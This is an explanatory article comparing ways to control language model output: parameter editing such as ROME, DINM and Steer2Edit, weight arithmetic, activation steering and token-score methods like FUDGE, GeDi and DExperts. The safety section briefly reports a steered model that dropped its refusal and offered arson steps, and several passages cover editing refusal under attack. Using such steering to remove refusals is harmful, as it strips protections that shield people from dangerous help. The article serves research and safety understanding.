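# Controlling what language models write: parameter editing compared with decoding-time control and fine-tuning

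## What is being controlled, and where each method acts

A large language model is a program that continues text. The same model can argue for a policy or against it, keep to one subject or drift to another, and refuse a dangerous request or help with it. Several methods can control which of these it does. Parameter editing changes a few of the numbers that make up the model, to alter one behaviour and leave the rest unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on examples or on people's preferences between answers. Decoding-time control leaves the model unchanged and intervenes while it writes. Experiments usually compare these methods with the simpler option of putting an instruction in the prompt.

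Editing a model or intervening in its computation requires access to the model's files. Researchers therefore run most of these experiments on openly released models, typically with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training). The leading commercial systems are larger, and the results may not hold for them.

### How a transformer produces text

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a whole text as the probability of its first token, times that of the second given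 the first, and so on. Early choices therefore affect later ones. For example, an answer that opens with "No" will usually go on to give reasons for it.

Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (34 in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google), and each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

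Every layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention heads, which look back over the earlier tokens, weigh how much each one matters at the current position, and copy information across. The second comes from a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one position at a time and contains two weight matrices. The first matrix compares the running vector x with a large set of stored patterns, the keys k₁, k₂ and so on. A non-linear function g turns each comparison into a strength. The second matrix then adds up stored vectors, the values v₁, v₂ and so on, each in proportion to the strength of its key:

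FFN(x) = g(x·k₁) v₁ + g(x·k₂) v₂ + …

Under this interpretation, the block works as a memory that retrieves stored content when it receives a familiar pattern. Many editing methods start from that idea.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. The software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question can produce an answer in favour of a policy once and against it the next time, so control has to be measured as a rate over many answers.

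### Four places to intervene

The prompt is the text the model reads before it starts to write. An instruction in the prompt changes the computation at every layer, but only indirectly, through what the model has learned about following instructions.

The weights are the entries of the model's matrices. They stay fixed while the model writes and are the same for every request, so a change to them is always present. Parameter editing and fine-tuning both change the weights.

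Activations are the vectors that pass through the matrices, and they exist only for the current request. Because each layer adds to the running vector, an engineer can add to it too. Activation steering typically replaces the activation x with x + αv, where the steering vector v is a direction associated with the desired behaviour and α is the control strength.

Token-score control acts at the last stage, raising or lowering some tokens' scores before the software picks a token. In the two-token example, adding 2 to the lower-scoring token's score changes the probabilities from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.27 and 0.73. Activation steering and token-score control together make up decoding-time control.

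Prompting is the baseline because it takes little effort and has proved hard to beat. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods get Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters to work a given concept into their answers. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. A newer steering method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), beat prompting on that benchmark, but its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant to the request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) then measured a wider range of damage from 23 methods on the same two models. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without also doing more damage overall.

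The prompting baseline is sensitive to phrasing and to the order of examples, according to *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of adaptation methods based on earlier literature. Results from Yang, Jiang and colleagues support this. On the 2-billion-parameter model, a prompt that another language model had written for the concept raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 2. A fixed template raised it by 0.77 and reduced relevance nearly three times as much. Any comparison with prompting therefore depends partly on how well the prompt is written. Prompts also lack a numerical setting for strength, so a user can write "strongly" or "slightly" but can't increase the strength by a tenth.

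### Stance, topic and safety behaviour

Stance is the side an answer takes. For example, one answer to "Should the government raise taxes on the wealthy?" might be "Yes, those with the most can best afford to pay for public services", and another "No, higher rates would drive investment away". The judging instructions in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) define stance as the direction and degree of substantive support in the response, and tell the judge not to infer what the model privately believes. Caveats count only if they change the net support. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) uses a five-point scale from one pole to the other, with a separate label for refusal. Refusals need their own label because a model that declines to answer has not become neutral. The political test in *SAE-SSV* (2025) counts a change of stance as a success only when the text reaches the new position, stays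 on the subject and makes a meaningful argument.

Changing what a model reports about other people's stances, such as whether a named senator supports a tax, is a separate task that is easy to confuse with this one. A model can report those stances without taking a side.

Topic control decides what an answer is about or which concept runs through it. Wu and colleagues use the Golden Gate Bridge as their example. Asked how to boil an egg, an ordinary model might say "Eight minutes in boiling water", while a model under topic control might say "Eight minutes in boiling water, about long enough to admire the towers of the Golden Gate Bridge". An answer that described only the bridge would include the concept but fail to answer the question. For this reason, the benchmark scores concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2 each and takes their harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero.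 A more practical use is choosing the topical focus of a summary, which Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian study with steering vectors in *Beyond Multiple Choice*.

Safety control concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests and, more broadly, whether it resists attempts to talk it out of its rules, avoids social bias and protects private information. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the unmodified model, Gemma-2-9B, declined to write a guide to arson, while the steered model offered simple steps. The example goes from safe to unsafe because most released models already refuse such requests. Control that makes a model safer must also be tested on harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would look safe if tested only on harmful ones.

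### Five measures of success

Suppose a developer edits a model to favour higher taxes on the wealthy, using the question above and a supportive answer. Reliability is how often the intended behaviour appears on the requests it was set up for, which here is the share of answers to that question that support higher taxes. Generalisation is whether the support also appears when the request changes form, such as "Is it fair to ask millionaires to pay more?" or the original question in Spanish. Locality means that everything outside the target stays the same, including the model's answers on rent control and its explanation of how income tax works. Side effects are losses in fluency, relevance, general ability or safety, for example if the edited model becomes worse at arithmetic. Durability is whether the support survives later training, for example when a customer trains the model on help-desk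 conversations.

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal definitions of the first three. An edit specifies an input and a target output, and its scope covers that input and related ones. The edited model should give the target output for inputs within the scope and the original model's output for all others. Reliability is the edited model's accuracy on the edited input, generalisation is its accuracy on rewordings of that input, and locality is the rate at which outputs outside the scope stay unchanged.

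The boundary between what an edit should change and what it should leave alone is fairly easy to draw for a fact. An edit that updates the president of the United States should not change the president of France, an example from *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024). The boundary is much less clear for a stance. The edit itself does not settle whether a model that now favours higher taxes on the wealthy should also favour an inheritance tax. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) makes the point formally: many different models fit the edited example equally well, and which one a method produces depends on biases in the method that researchers understand poorly.

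Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that an edit will pass the next. In a case similar to the tax example, *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) edited what models report about the views of American public figures. An answer scored 0 if it missed the target stance, 1 if it stated the stance with no evidence or with unsourced or contradictory evidence, and 2 if it backed the stance with consistent evidence. After an edit with ROME, a method that rewrites one feed-forward matrix, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 0.99 on the edited question. It picked the target stance in 95 percent of plain multiple-choice questions, but succeeded in only 33 percent when it had to go over the evidence first. Locality was worse still, with the average score on the same person's views about other issues falling from 1.73 before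 the edit to 0.08 after it. An answer can score 1 even when its evidence contradicts the stance. An edited Mistral model, for example, stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then cited a bill to ban assault weapons as her work.

Even reliability depends on how it is tested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that methods with success rates of about 96 percent in customary editing tests averaged 38.5 percent when a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to answer ordinary questions unaided. The customary tests give the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it generates each new one, and cut the output off at the right length. Both steps hide mistakes that a user would see. Tests of generalisation can instead make an edit look worse than it is, because the model may already have been inconsistent before the edit,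 and a tester who doesn't check this could blame the edit. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model changed its stance at least once under simple paraphrasing, and Mistral reversed its stance in 11 cases.

Locality and side effects overlap but are not the same. A standard locality test uses only a few unrelated questions, so it can miss a general decline in ability. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tasks, which is a failure of locality but not a loss of ability. Durability applies only to changes in the weights, since a steering vector or a prompt lasts as long as someone keeps applying it. Further edits can also weaken a change. Yao and colleagues found that ROME held up through 10 successive edits but had degraded by the 100th.

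### What each method needs and costs

The methods also differ in practical ways that a score does not measure. The table includes LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and keeps the original weights frozen. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models*, note that LoRA adds no delay when the model runs, whereas decoding methods that use a separate classifier can add computation at every use.

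| Method | What changes | Data it needs | Off switch | Cost at each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | None, or a few examples | Yes: leave the prompt out | Extra tokens to read |
| Parameter editing | Chosen weights | A request and target answer for each edit | Only by undoing the edit or restoring the old weights | None |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially all weights | From dozens of examples to large sets of human preferences | Only by restoring the old weights | None |
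| LoRA | A small addition to the weights | Dozens of examples or more | Yes, while the addition is a separate file | None once merged into the weights |
| Activation steering | The running vector | From one contrasting pair of texts to a hundred or so examples | Yes | Usually one small addition per token and steered layer |
| Token-score control | Next-token scores | A word list, or a trained classifier or second model | Yes | From almost nothing to running a second model |

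The low data figures are minimums and do not guarantee good results. Cao and colleagues built steering vectors from a single pair of opposite statements, and their control was largely ineffective. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

Editing and fine-tuning differ in degree, although their separate rows suggest a sharper distinction. Both change weights, and a fine-tune confined to one layer and one example is small and targeted enough to count as an edit. Yang, Sun and colleagues list fine-tuning as one of four kinds of model editing, and *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) also includes methods that work through prompts or decoding and change no weights. Yao and colleagues tried both approaches at the same location in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Ordinary fine-tuning of the layer that ROME targets scored 99.9 percent on reliability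 and 1.0 percent on locality, while ROME scored 99.8 and 93.6. Since the location was the same, the difference in locality must come from how each method computed the change and what it did to protect the rest of the model's behavior.

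## How parameter editing changes behaviour

Researchers first developed parameter editing to update facts. A model trained before an election keeps naming the old president, and retraining the whole model to correct one answer is expensive. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) corrects such an answer by changing a single matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues designed ROME mainly to test a theory of where models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022), but methods that edit style and refusal use similar arithmetic.

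### Writing a fact with ROME

To find where a model stores facts, Meng and colleagues ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the first run, the model received a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of a feed-forward block recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes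 the last token of the subject's name.

ROME rewrites W, the second matrix of one such block. It treats W as a store that returns a value for each key, so an edit needs a key k for the subject and a new value t for the new fact. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", records the vector that enters W at the last token, and takes the average.
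2. Find the value. An optimiser searches for the vector that would make the model predict "Paris" if the block produced it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the building stays a building. The weights do not change during this search.
3. Write the pair into W with a formula:

W′ = W + (t − Wk) dᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k / (k·C⁻¹k)

The term t − Wk is the gap between the desired output and the current one. The vector d is an input direction, scaled so that d·k = 1, and C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text. Multiplying a column vector by a row vector gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. For any input x, the new output is Wx + (d·x)(t − Wk). The edited key k therefore produces exactly t, and the output for any other input shifts along t − Wk in proportion to that input's overlap with d.

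A small example shows that the locality of an edit depends on how much other inputs overlap with the edited one. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let C be the identity too. If the key is (1, 0) and the target is (1, 2), the gap is (0, 2), d equals the key, and the update is [[0, 0], [2, 0]], with each inner bracket a row. The edited matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 2) and still returns (0, 1) unchanged, because (0, 1) has no overlap with the key. But the input (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.8, so the edit has an unintended effect on its second output, which rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, from 0.6 to 2.2.

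The matrix C reduces this problem for inputs that occur often. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ reduces the overlap between d and common keys. Suppose the sample held only two keys, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Then C = [[1.64, 0.48], [0.48, 0.36]], and d becomes (1, −1.33). The input (0.8, 0.6) now has no overlap with d, so the edit does not affect it. The input (0, 1), which was not in the sample, shifts by −2.67. Reducing the effect on sampled inputs can therefore increase the effect on others. This can also happen with real keys, although their thousands of dimensions leave far more room to avoid overlap.

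The method worked well for facts. Meng and colleagues wrote 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the true one in nearly all cases, and in 96.4 percent of rewordings. On similar subjects that should not have changed, the model preferred the right answer 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this to 40.4 percent. The edits also worked in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark does not teach it that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle, which needs a second edit.

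Later methods address the weaknesses of this scheme. MEMIT, by members of the same group, extends ROME to many facts at once. According to *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that a chosen set of protected inputs does not use, so that outputs for those inputs stay the same. A revised version of ROME, r-ROME, prevents the sudden collapse that sequential ROME edits can cause, but the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on other tasks still declines slowly as r-ROME edits accumulate.

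### Why a stance or a refusal is harder to write

ROME needs a subject, whose last token supplies the key, and a short target, such as "Paris", which the optimiser can make more probable. A stance on a policy has neither. The key for "Should the government raise taxes on the wealthy?" could come from "government", "taxes" or "wealthy", and "Is it fair to ask millionaires to pay more?" contains none of those words. A single token does not settle the answer either, because making "Yes" more probable does not guarantee that the argument after it supports the tax, and a supportive answer can begin in many other ways.

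Refusal has the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* that attacks on a model's safety training often run over several sentences with no clear subject, and that an answer is harmful because of its meaning in context, not particular words. They therefore left ROME and MEMIT out of their experiments.

Some stances do have a subject. Cao and colleagues could apply ROME to public figures' reported views because each question named a person. Those edits spilled over badly onto the same person's other views, and the overlap example suggests why. If the key stands for the person, every question about that person matches it.

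Sun and colleagues tried to write refusal into Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, as if it were a fact. They used AlphaEdit, with activations from harmful prompts as keys, activations from refusals as values, and harmless prompts as the protected set. The refusal rate under attack barely changed, from 49.9 to 50.3 percent. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the strict protection and to editing only one layer. The number of layers cannot be the whole explanation, because another method, DINM, also edits one feed-forward matrix and makes the same model refuse far more often. DINM edits a different layer and computes the change differently.

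### DINM: finding a layer and tuning it

DINM, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced, stands for Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring, after a technique from surgery. It needs no subject because it works from the contrast between two whole answers. One example is enough for an edit: a harmful question wrapped in an attack prompt, an unsafe answer and a safe one. The procedure then runs as follows:

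1. Locate a layer. DINM passes the safe and the unsafe answer through the model, compares the running vectors h after every layer, and picks the layer where the distance ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖ is largest.
2. Choose the weights. Within that layer DINM selects the second feed-forward matrix, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, and freezes everything else.
3. Define what to minimise: L = c·Lₑ + L_c. The edit loss Lₑ is −log P(safe answer | attack), which falls as the safe answer becomes more probable. The constraint L_c measures how far the model's predictions on an ordinary question have moved from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The weight c is 0.1.
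4. Take ten gradient steps on the chosen matrix.

The last step is ordinary training, but DINM still counts as an edit because it trains a single matrix on a single example.

The choice of layer affects how often the edited model gives safe answers. In Mistral-7B, an open model, step 1 picked layer 32, the last layer, for all 1,350 test examples. Editing that layer gave safe answers 96.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.9 percent for layer 1, 76.7 percent for layer 15 and 77.6 percent for layer 31. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, step 1 picked layer 29 for 1,147 examples and layers 30 or 32 for the rest.

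It is less certain that the distance in step 1 finds the layer responsible for unsafe answers. The running vector tends to grow longer with depth, which can increase the distance between the vectors for any two texts. Raw distance may therefore favour late layers whatever the texts are about. In Mistral, step 1 always selects the last layer. That could be because toxicity is concentrated there, but the growth in vector length would explain it equally well.

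DINM also appends a sentence to every user's request, asking the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable. Without this sentence, the average for Mistral fell from 96.6 to 80.3 percent, so part of the effect comes from prompting rather than from the edit. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed the constraint L_c, the average score on general tasks changed little, from 26.3 to 26.7 for Llama and from 21.7 to 20.9 for Mistral. The one ordinary question that L_c uses per edit is evidently too little to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

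Wang, Zhang and colleagues also propose that DINM works by partly erasing the weights that produce toxic text, while fine-tuning leaves those weights in place and steers activity around them. Their evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that scores how toxic a set of weights is. After DINM, the score of the edited matrix in Mistral was 2.72 percent lower, and the activations entering the matrix were unchanged. After fine-tuning, the score was almost unchanged but the activations had shifted. However, DINM freezes everything before the edited matrix, so the same input has to produce the same activations there whether or not the edit erased anything. The remaining evidence for erasure is the 2.72 percent reduction, which is small for such a large change in behaviour. The researchers describe the mechanism as hypothetical.

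### Adding and subtracting fine-tunes

Weight arithmetic avoids the search for a subject or a layer altogether. It lets training find the change, and then treats that change as something to calculate with. Ilharco and colleagues introduced the basic object, the task vector, in 2023. It is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

If training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.06. Adding the whole vector to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model. Adding half of it sets the weight to 0.53, which should produce a weaker form of the behaviour. Subtracting it sets the weight to 0.44, which should suppress the behaviour. Vectors from several fine-tunes can also be summed. The effects on behaviour are not guaranteed, because a model's output is not a linear function of its weights,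 so half the change in the weights need not produce half the change in behaviour. Applying a task vector resembles an edit, but it can change every weight that training changed.

Plain subtraction can also remove too much. A model trained on toxic instructions learns both to follow instructions and to be toxic, so subtracting its task vector would weaken both. Ext-Sub, one of the methods that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, trains one model on helpful instructions and another on toxic ones, then uses both to isolate the harmful part before subtracting it.

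Style Arithmetic, from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, builds on a similar contrast. They fine-tuned one model on answers in one style and a second model on answers to the same task in the opposite style, for example verbose and concise. The style vector is the difference between the two:

σ = θ_verbose − θ_concise = τ_verbose − τ_concise

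Subtracting the concise model's weights from the verbose model's gives σ. The original weights cancel out, and ideally so does whatever both models learned about the task, which leaves the difference in style. The controlled model is then θ + λσ, where θ is the weights of the concise model or any other model with the same architecture, and λ is the control strength. For example, if a weight is 0.48 in the concise model and 0.56 in the verbose one, starting from the concise model with λ = 0.5 gives 0.52. With λ = 1.5 it gives 0.60, which is higher than in either trained model.

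Moving the weights beyond those of two fine-tuned models can also move behaviour beyond theirs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked for two adjectives to describe a teacher and measured vocabulary in syllables per word. A model fine-tuned on easy vocabulary averaged 1.60, and one fine-tuned on hard vocabulary averaged 1.94. Style Arithmetic produced one answer within this range, at 1.76, and two outside it, at 1.12 and 2.31. The 2.31 answer praised a teacher's "erudition and pedagogical efficacy". An earlier method, described in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024), also fine-tuned a model for each extreme of an attribute, but only interpolated between the two.

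Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested how closely the measured style followed a straight line as λ changed, using seven combinations of task and style on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba. The average error was 0.0073 for Style Arithmetic and 0.0128 for fine-tuning a separate model on a mixture of the two styles. The fine-tuned mixtures followed the line more closely than Style Arithmetic for length, sentiment and politeness in chat, but much less closely for mathematics and code. Blending the internal vectors of the two models during generation was slightly more accurate than Style Arithmetic, with an average error of 0.0067, but it requires running both models for every answer.

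Style vectors also carry over to other models and tasks, at reduced strength. Wang, Zhou and colleagues added vectors learned from chat data to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. On average, each unit of λ changed the style 58 percent as much as in the original setting. For mathematics problems the figure was between 29 and 44 percent, depending on the style. Part of the reason may be that a longer answer adds context in a conversation but intermediate steps in a calculation. The vectors are also not fully independent, since changing the length of answers changed how complex their sentences were. The main practical drawback of the method is that each new style requires two fine-tuned models.

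### Writing a steering vector into the weights

A steering vector is cheaper to obtain than a style vector, because the model only has to process contrasting texts and nobody has to train it. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, turn such a vector into a weight edit. They run a model on 10,000 harmless instructions, with and without a system prompt that asks for a style such as pessimism, and average the difference in activations. Each layer yields a candidate direction, and another language model judges which candidate works best. They scale that direction to length 1, call it r, and apply the same formula to every matrix that writes into the residual stream:

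W′ = W + α r rᵀW

After the edit, a matrix that produced the output o instead produces o + α(r·o)r. This multiplies the component of o along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. Subtracting the second term instead of adding it, with α = 1, removes that component.

This edit uses one direction and one strength throughout the model, although some parts may have nothing to do with the style. Steer2Edit, the method of Sun and colleagues, sets the edit for each part separately. The parts are individual attention heads and individual neurons of the feed-forward blocks, and the matrix W for each of them turns an input h into an output Wh that enters the residual stream. The steering vector v for a part is the average output of its block in answers that show the behaviour, minus the average in answers that do not. Every part receives a rank-one update:

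ΔW = λ u kᵀ

For an input h, the edit changes the output by λ(k·h)u. The vector u sets the direction of the change, k determines which inputs trigger it, and λ sets its size. Sun and colleagues derive u, k and λ in that order.

#### The output direction

The edit should change the output only along v. For any direction z perpendicular to v, the change along z is λ(z·u)(k·h), which must be zero for every input h. If the edit is nonzero, k·h is nonzero for some inputs, so z·u must be zero. Since this holds for every such z, u must be parallel to v. Sun and colleagues therefore set u = v/‖v‖.

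#### The input direction

Next, the edit should act most strongly on the inputs where the part already influences the behaviour. The score s(h) = v·Wh = (Wᵀv)·h measures that influence, and the edit changes it by λ‖v‖(k·h). Sun and colleagues choose k so that, across inputs, this change correlates as strongly as possible with the original score, whether positively or negatively. Setting k = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖ makes the change an exact multiple of the score, so the correlation is 1 or −1, the strongest possible. A feed-forward neuron's input is a single number, so k reduces to a plus or minus sign.

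Xu and Sheng's formula uses the same two directions. Its term r rᵀW is the product of the column r and the row (Wᵀr)ᵀ, so its output direction is r and its input direction is Wᵀr. The methods differ only in how they compute the steering vectors and in the size and sign of the edit. Xu and Sheng use one α for all matrices, while Sun and colleagues calculate a λ for each part.

#### The importance score

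The size depends on how much a part contributes to the behaviour on average. If μ is the part's average input, its average score is v·Wμ. Raw scores are hard to compare, because some layers produce much longer vectors than others, so Sun and colleagues divide by the lengths of both vectors. The result is a cosine:

g = v·Wμ / (‖v‖ ‖Wμ‖) = cos(v, Wμ)

It ranges from −1, when a part's average output points directly against the behaviour, to 1, when that output points directly towards it.

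#### The size of the edit

The sizes should favour parts with large scores, leave most parts alone, and stay moderate overall. Sun and colleagues express this by choosing the sizes λᵢ that maximise

Σ gᵢλᵢ − ρ(β Σ|λᵢ| + ((1 − β)/2) Σ λᵢ²)

Here ρ sets the total penalty on editing, and β, which the paper writes as α, sets how much of the penalty pushes small edits to exactly zero. Each λ can be solved for on its own, since no term mixes two parts. For a positive λ, the derivative is g − ρβ − ρ(1 − β)λ. Setting it to zero gives λ = (g − ρβ)/(ρ(1 − β)), which is positive only if g exceeds ρβ. Negative values work the same way with the signs reversed. If g lies between −ρβ and ρβ, neither solution is valid and the best choice is zero. Together the cases give the soft-threshold rule:

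λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρβ, 0) / (ρ(1 − β))

For attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the final search for good safety settings covered values of ρ from 0.16 to 0.24 and of β from 0.70 to 0.90. Take the middle of both ranges, ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.8. The threshold is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the denominator is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A head with a score of 0.20 then gets an edit of size (0.20 − 0.16)/0.04 = 1. If an input gives k·h = 0.5, the head's output moves by 0.5 along the steering direction. Other scores give these sizes:

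| Importance score g | Amount beyond the threshold | Edit size λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.24 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| −0.18 | 0.02 | −0.5 |

The negative edit in the last row weakens a head that normally counteracts the behaviour. On the average input, positive and negative edits both move the output towards v.

The rule is sensitive to its settings. With β still at 0.8, a score of 0.20 gives an edit of 2.25 at ρ = 0.16 and only 0.17 at ρ = 0.24, a more than thirteenfold difference across the search range. Sun and colleagues call ρ a budget, but a larger ρ means smaller edits. The formula needs no training, but it does need a search for suitable settings. The first round of Sun and colleagues' search covers 125 combinations and discards any that make the model produce broken text on 20 simple prompts.

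### How far the derivation goes

The proofs show that each choice is optimal for the goal Sun and colleagues set at that step, but not that the goals are the right ones, so they also tested the choices by replacing them one at a time. They multiplied a score for the target behaviour by a score for general ability and averaged the results over six models, two each for safety, truthfulness and shorter reasoning. The full method scored 0.427. Using the raw average score instead of the cosine lowered this to 0.039, because layers with long vectors then dominated the edit. Dropping the part of the penalty that sets small edits to zero gave 0.076. Replacing the input direction with the average input had a smaller effect, giving 0.309. In the truthfulness test on Gemma-2-2B, however, the version that edited every part did slightly better than the full method.

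Because the importance score relies on averages, it can also miss heads whose effects vary between prompts. A head that pushes strongly towards refusal on some prompts and equally strongly away from it on others averages out to zero and receives no edit. The derivation also takes the steering vector as given, so errors in the vector carry over into the edit. To obtain the vector for safety, Sun and colleagues contrasted refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. These two sets differ in subject matter as well as in whether the model refused, so the vector may partly encode harmful topics rather than refusal.

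The edits that worked best for safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat changed a small number of attention heads, mostly in later layers, and left the feed-forward neurons almost untouched. To shorten a model's reasoning, the method had to change many feed-forward neurons across the network. The safety result is hard to reconcile with DINM's account of toxic regions, because DINM changed refusal in the same Llama model by editing only a feed-forward matrix. Edits to different parts of a model can evidently change the same behaviour, so an edit's success at one location is weak evidence that the model stores the behaviour there.

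## How decoding-time control and fine-tuning change behaviour

Decoding-time control leaves the model's weights unchanged, and in fine-tuning, training determines which weights change. Parameter editing requires someone to choose which weights to change, often on weak evidence about where in the model a behaviour comes from.

### Changing the scores of the next token

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the rule for token-score control as

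z′ = z + λs

Here z is the token's original score, s measures how well the token suits the goal, and λ is the control strength. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, the rule multiplies each token's probability by exp(λs) and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model is about to answer "Should the government raise taxes on the wealthy?" and can open only with "No", "Perhaps" or "Yes". Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, and a developer who wants support for the tax sets s to −1, 0 and 1:

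| Control strength λ | Scores | "No" | "Perhaps" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Camargo proves that a suitable s can produce any probabilities for the next token, as long as the original model gives every token involved a nonzero probability. The hard part is finding good values of s, and the methods differ mainly in where they get them.

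### Four early methods and a recent one

One source is a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to have some attribute, such as supporting the tax. Bayes' rule gives the exact way to use it:

P(token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far, token)

The first factor on the right is the language model's own probability. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if this token comes next. Suppose the second factor is 0.1 for "No", 0.5 for "Perhaps" and 0.9 for "Yes". Multiplying the factors and rescaling changes the three tokens' probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. "Perhaps" becomes the most likely opening because the original model gave it a much higher probability than "Yes".

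*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) builds directly on this rule. It trains the classifier on the beginnings of texts, each labelled by whether the complete text has the attribute, so the classifier learns to predict how a text will turn out. In one test, FUDGE had to write the second line of a couplet in exactly ten syllables, rhyming with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

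Checking every candidate this way is slow. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and an ordinary classifier has to process each one separately. FUDGE checks only the 200 most probable. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to check them all. They trained a small language model to write in either of two modes, such as positive and negative, depending on a label. One pass in each mode gives the probability of every possible next token under both labels. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives

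P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / (P(text | positive) + P(text | negative))

The comparison also cancels out what the two modes share. A model trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability in both modes, so those words barely affect the result.

GeDi departs from Bayes' rule in several ways. It adjusts the estimate for the length of the text and discards many of the candidates least likely to belong to the wanted class. It also raises the classifier's probability to a power to strengthen the classifier's influence, and Krause and colleagues found this step the most important for control. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the recommended power of 30 when they compared GeDi with their own method, *DExperts*. At that setting, a token with a classifier probability of 0.9 gains a 34-fold advantage over one with 0.8.

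DExperts itself needs no classifier. It takes the difference between the scores of two other language models:

z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Liu and colleagues got the scores z⁺ from an expert model they fine-tuned on text with the wanted attribute, and z⁻ from an anti-expert they fine-tuned on text with the opposite attribute. In the tax example, the expert's scores are 1, 1 and 2 and the anti-expert's are 2, 1 and 1. The differences are −1, 0 and 1, so setting α to 1 or 2 gives the last two rows of the table. Subtracting the scores cancels anything the two models share, much as the shared task cancels in Style Arithmetic's difference between two sets of weights. To reduce toxicity, Liu and colleagues therefore trained the expert on harmless comments and the anti-expert on toxic ones from the same collection.

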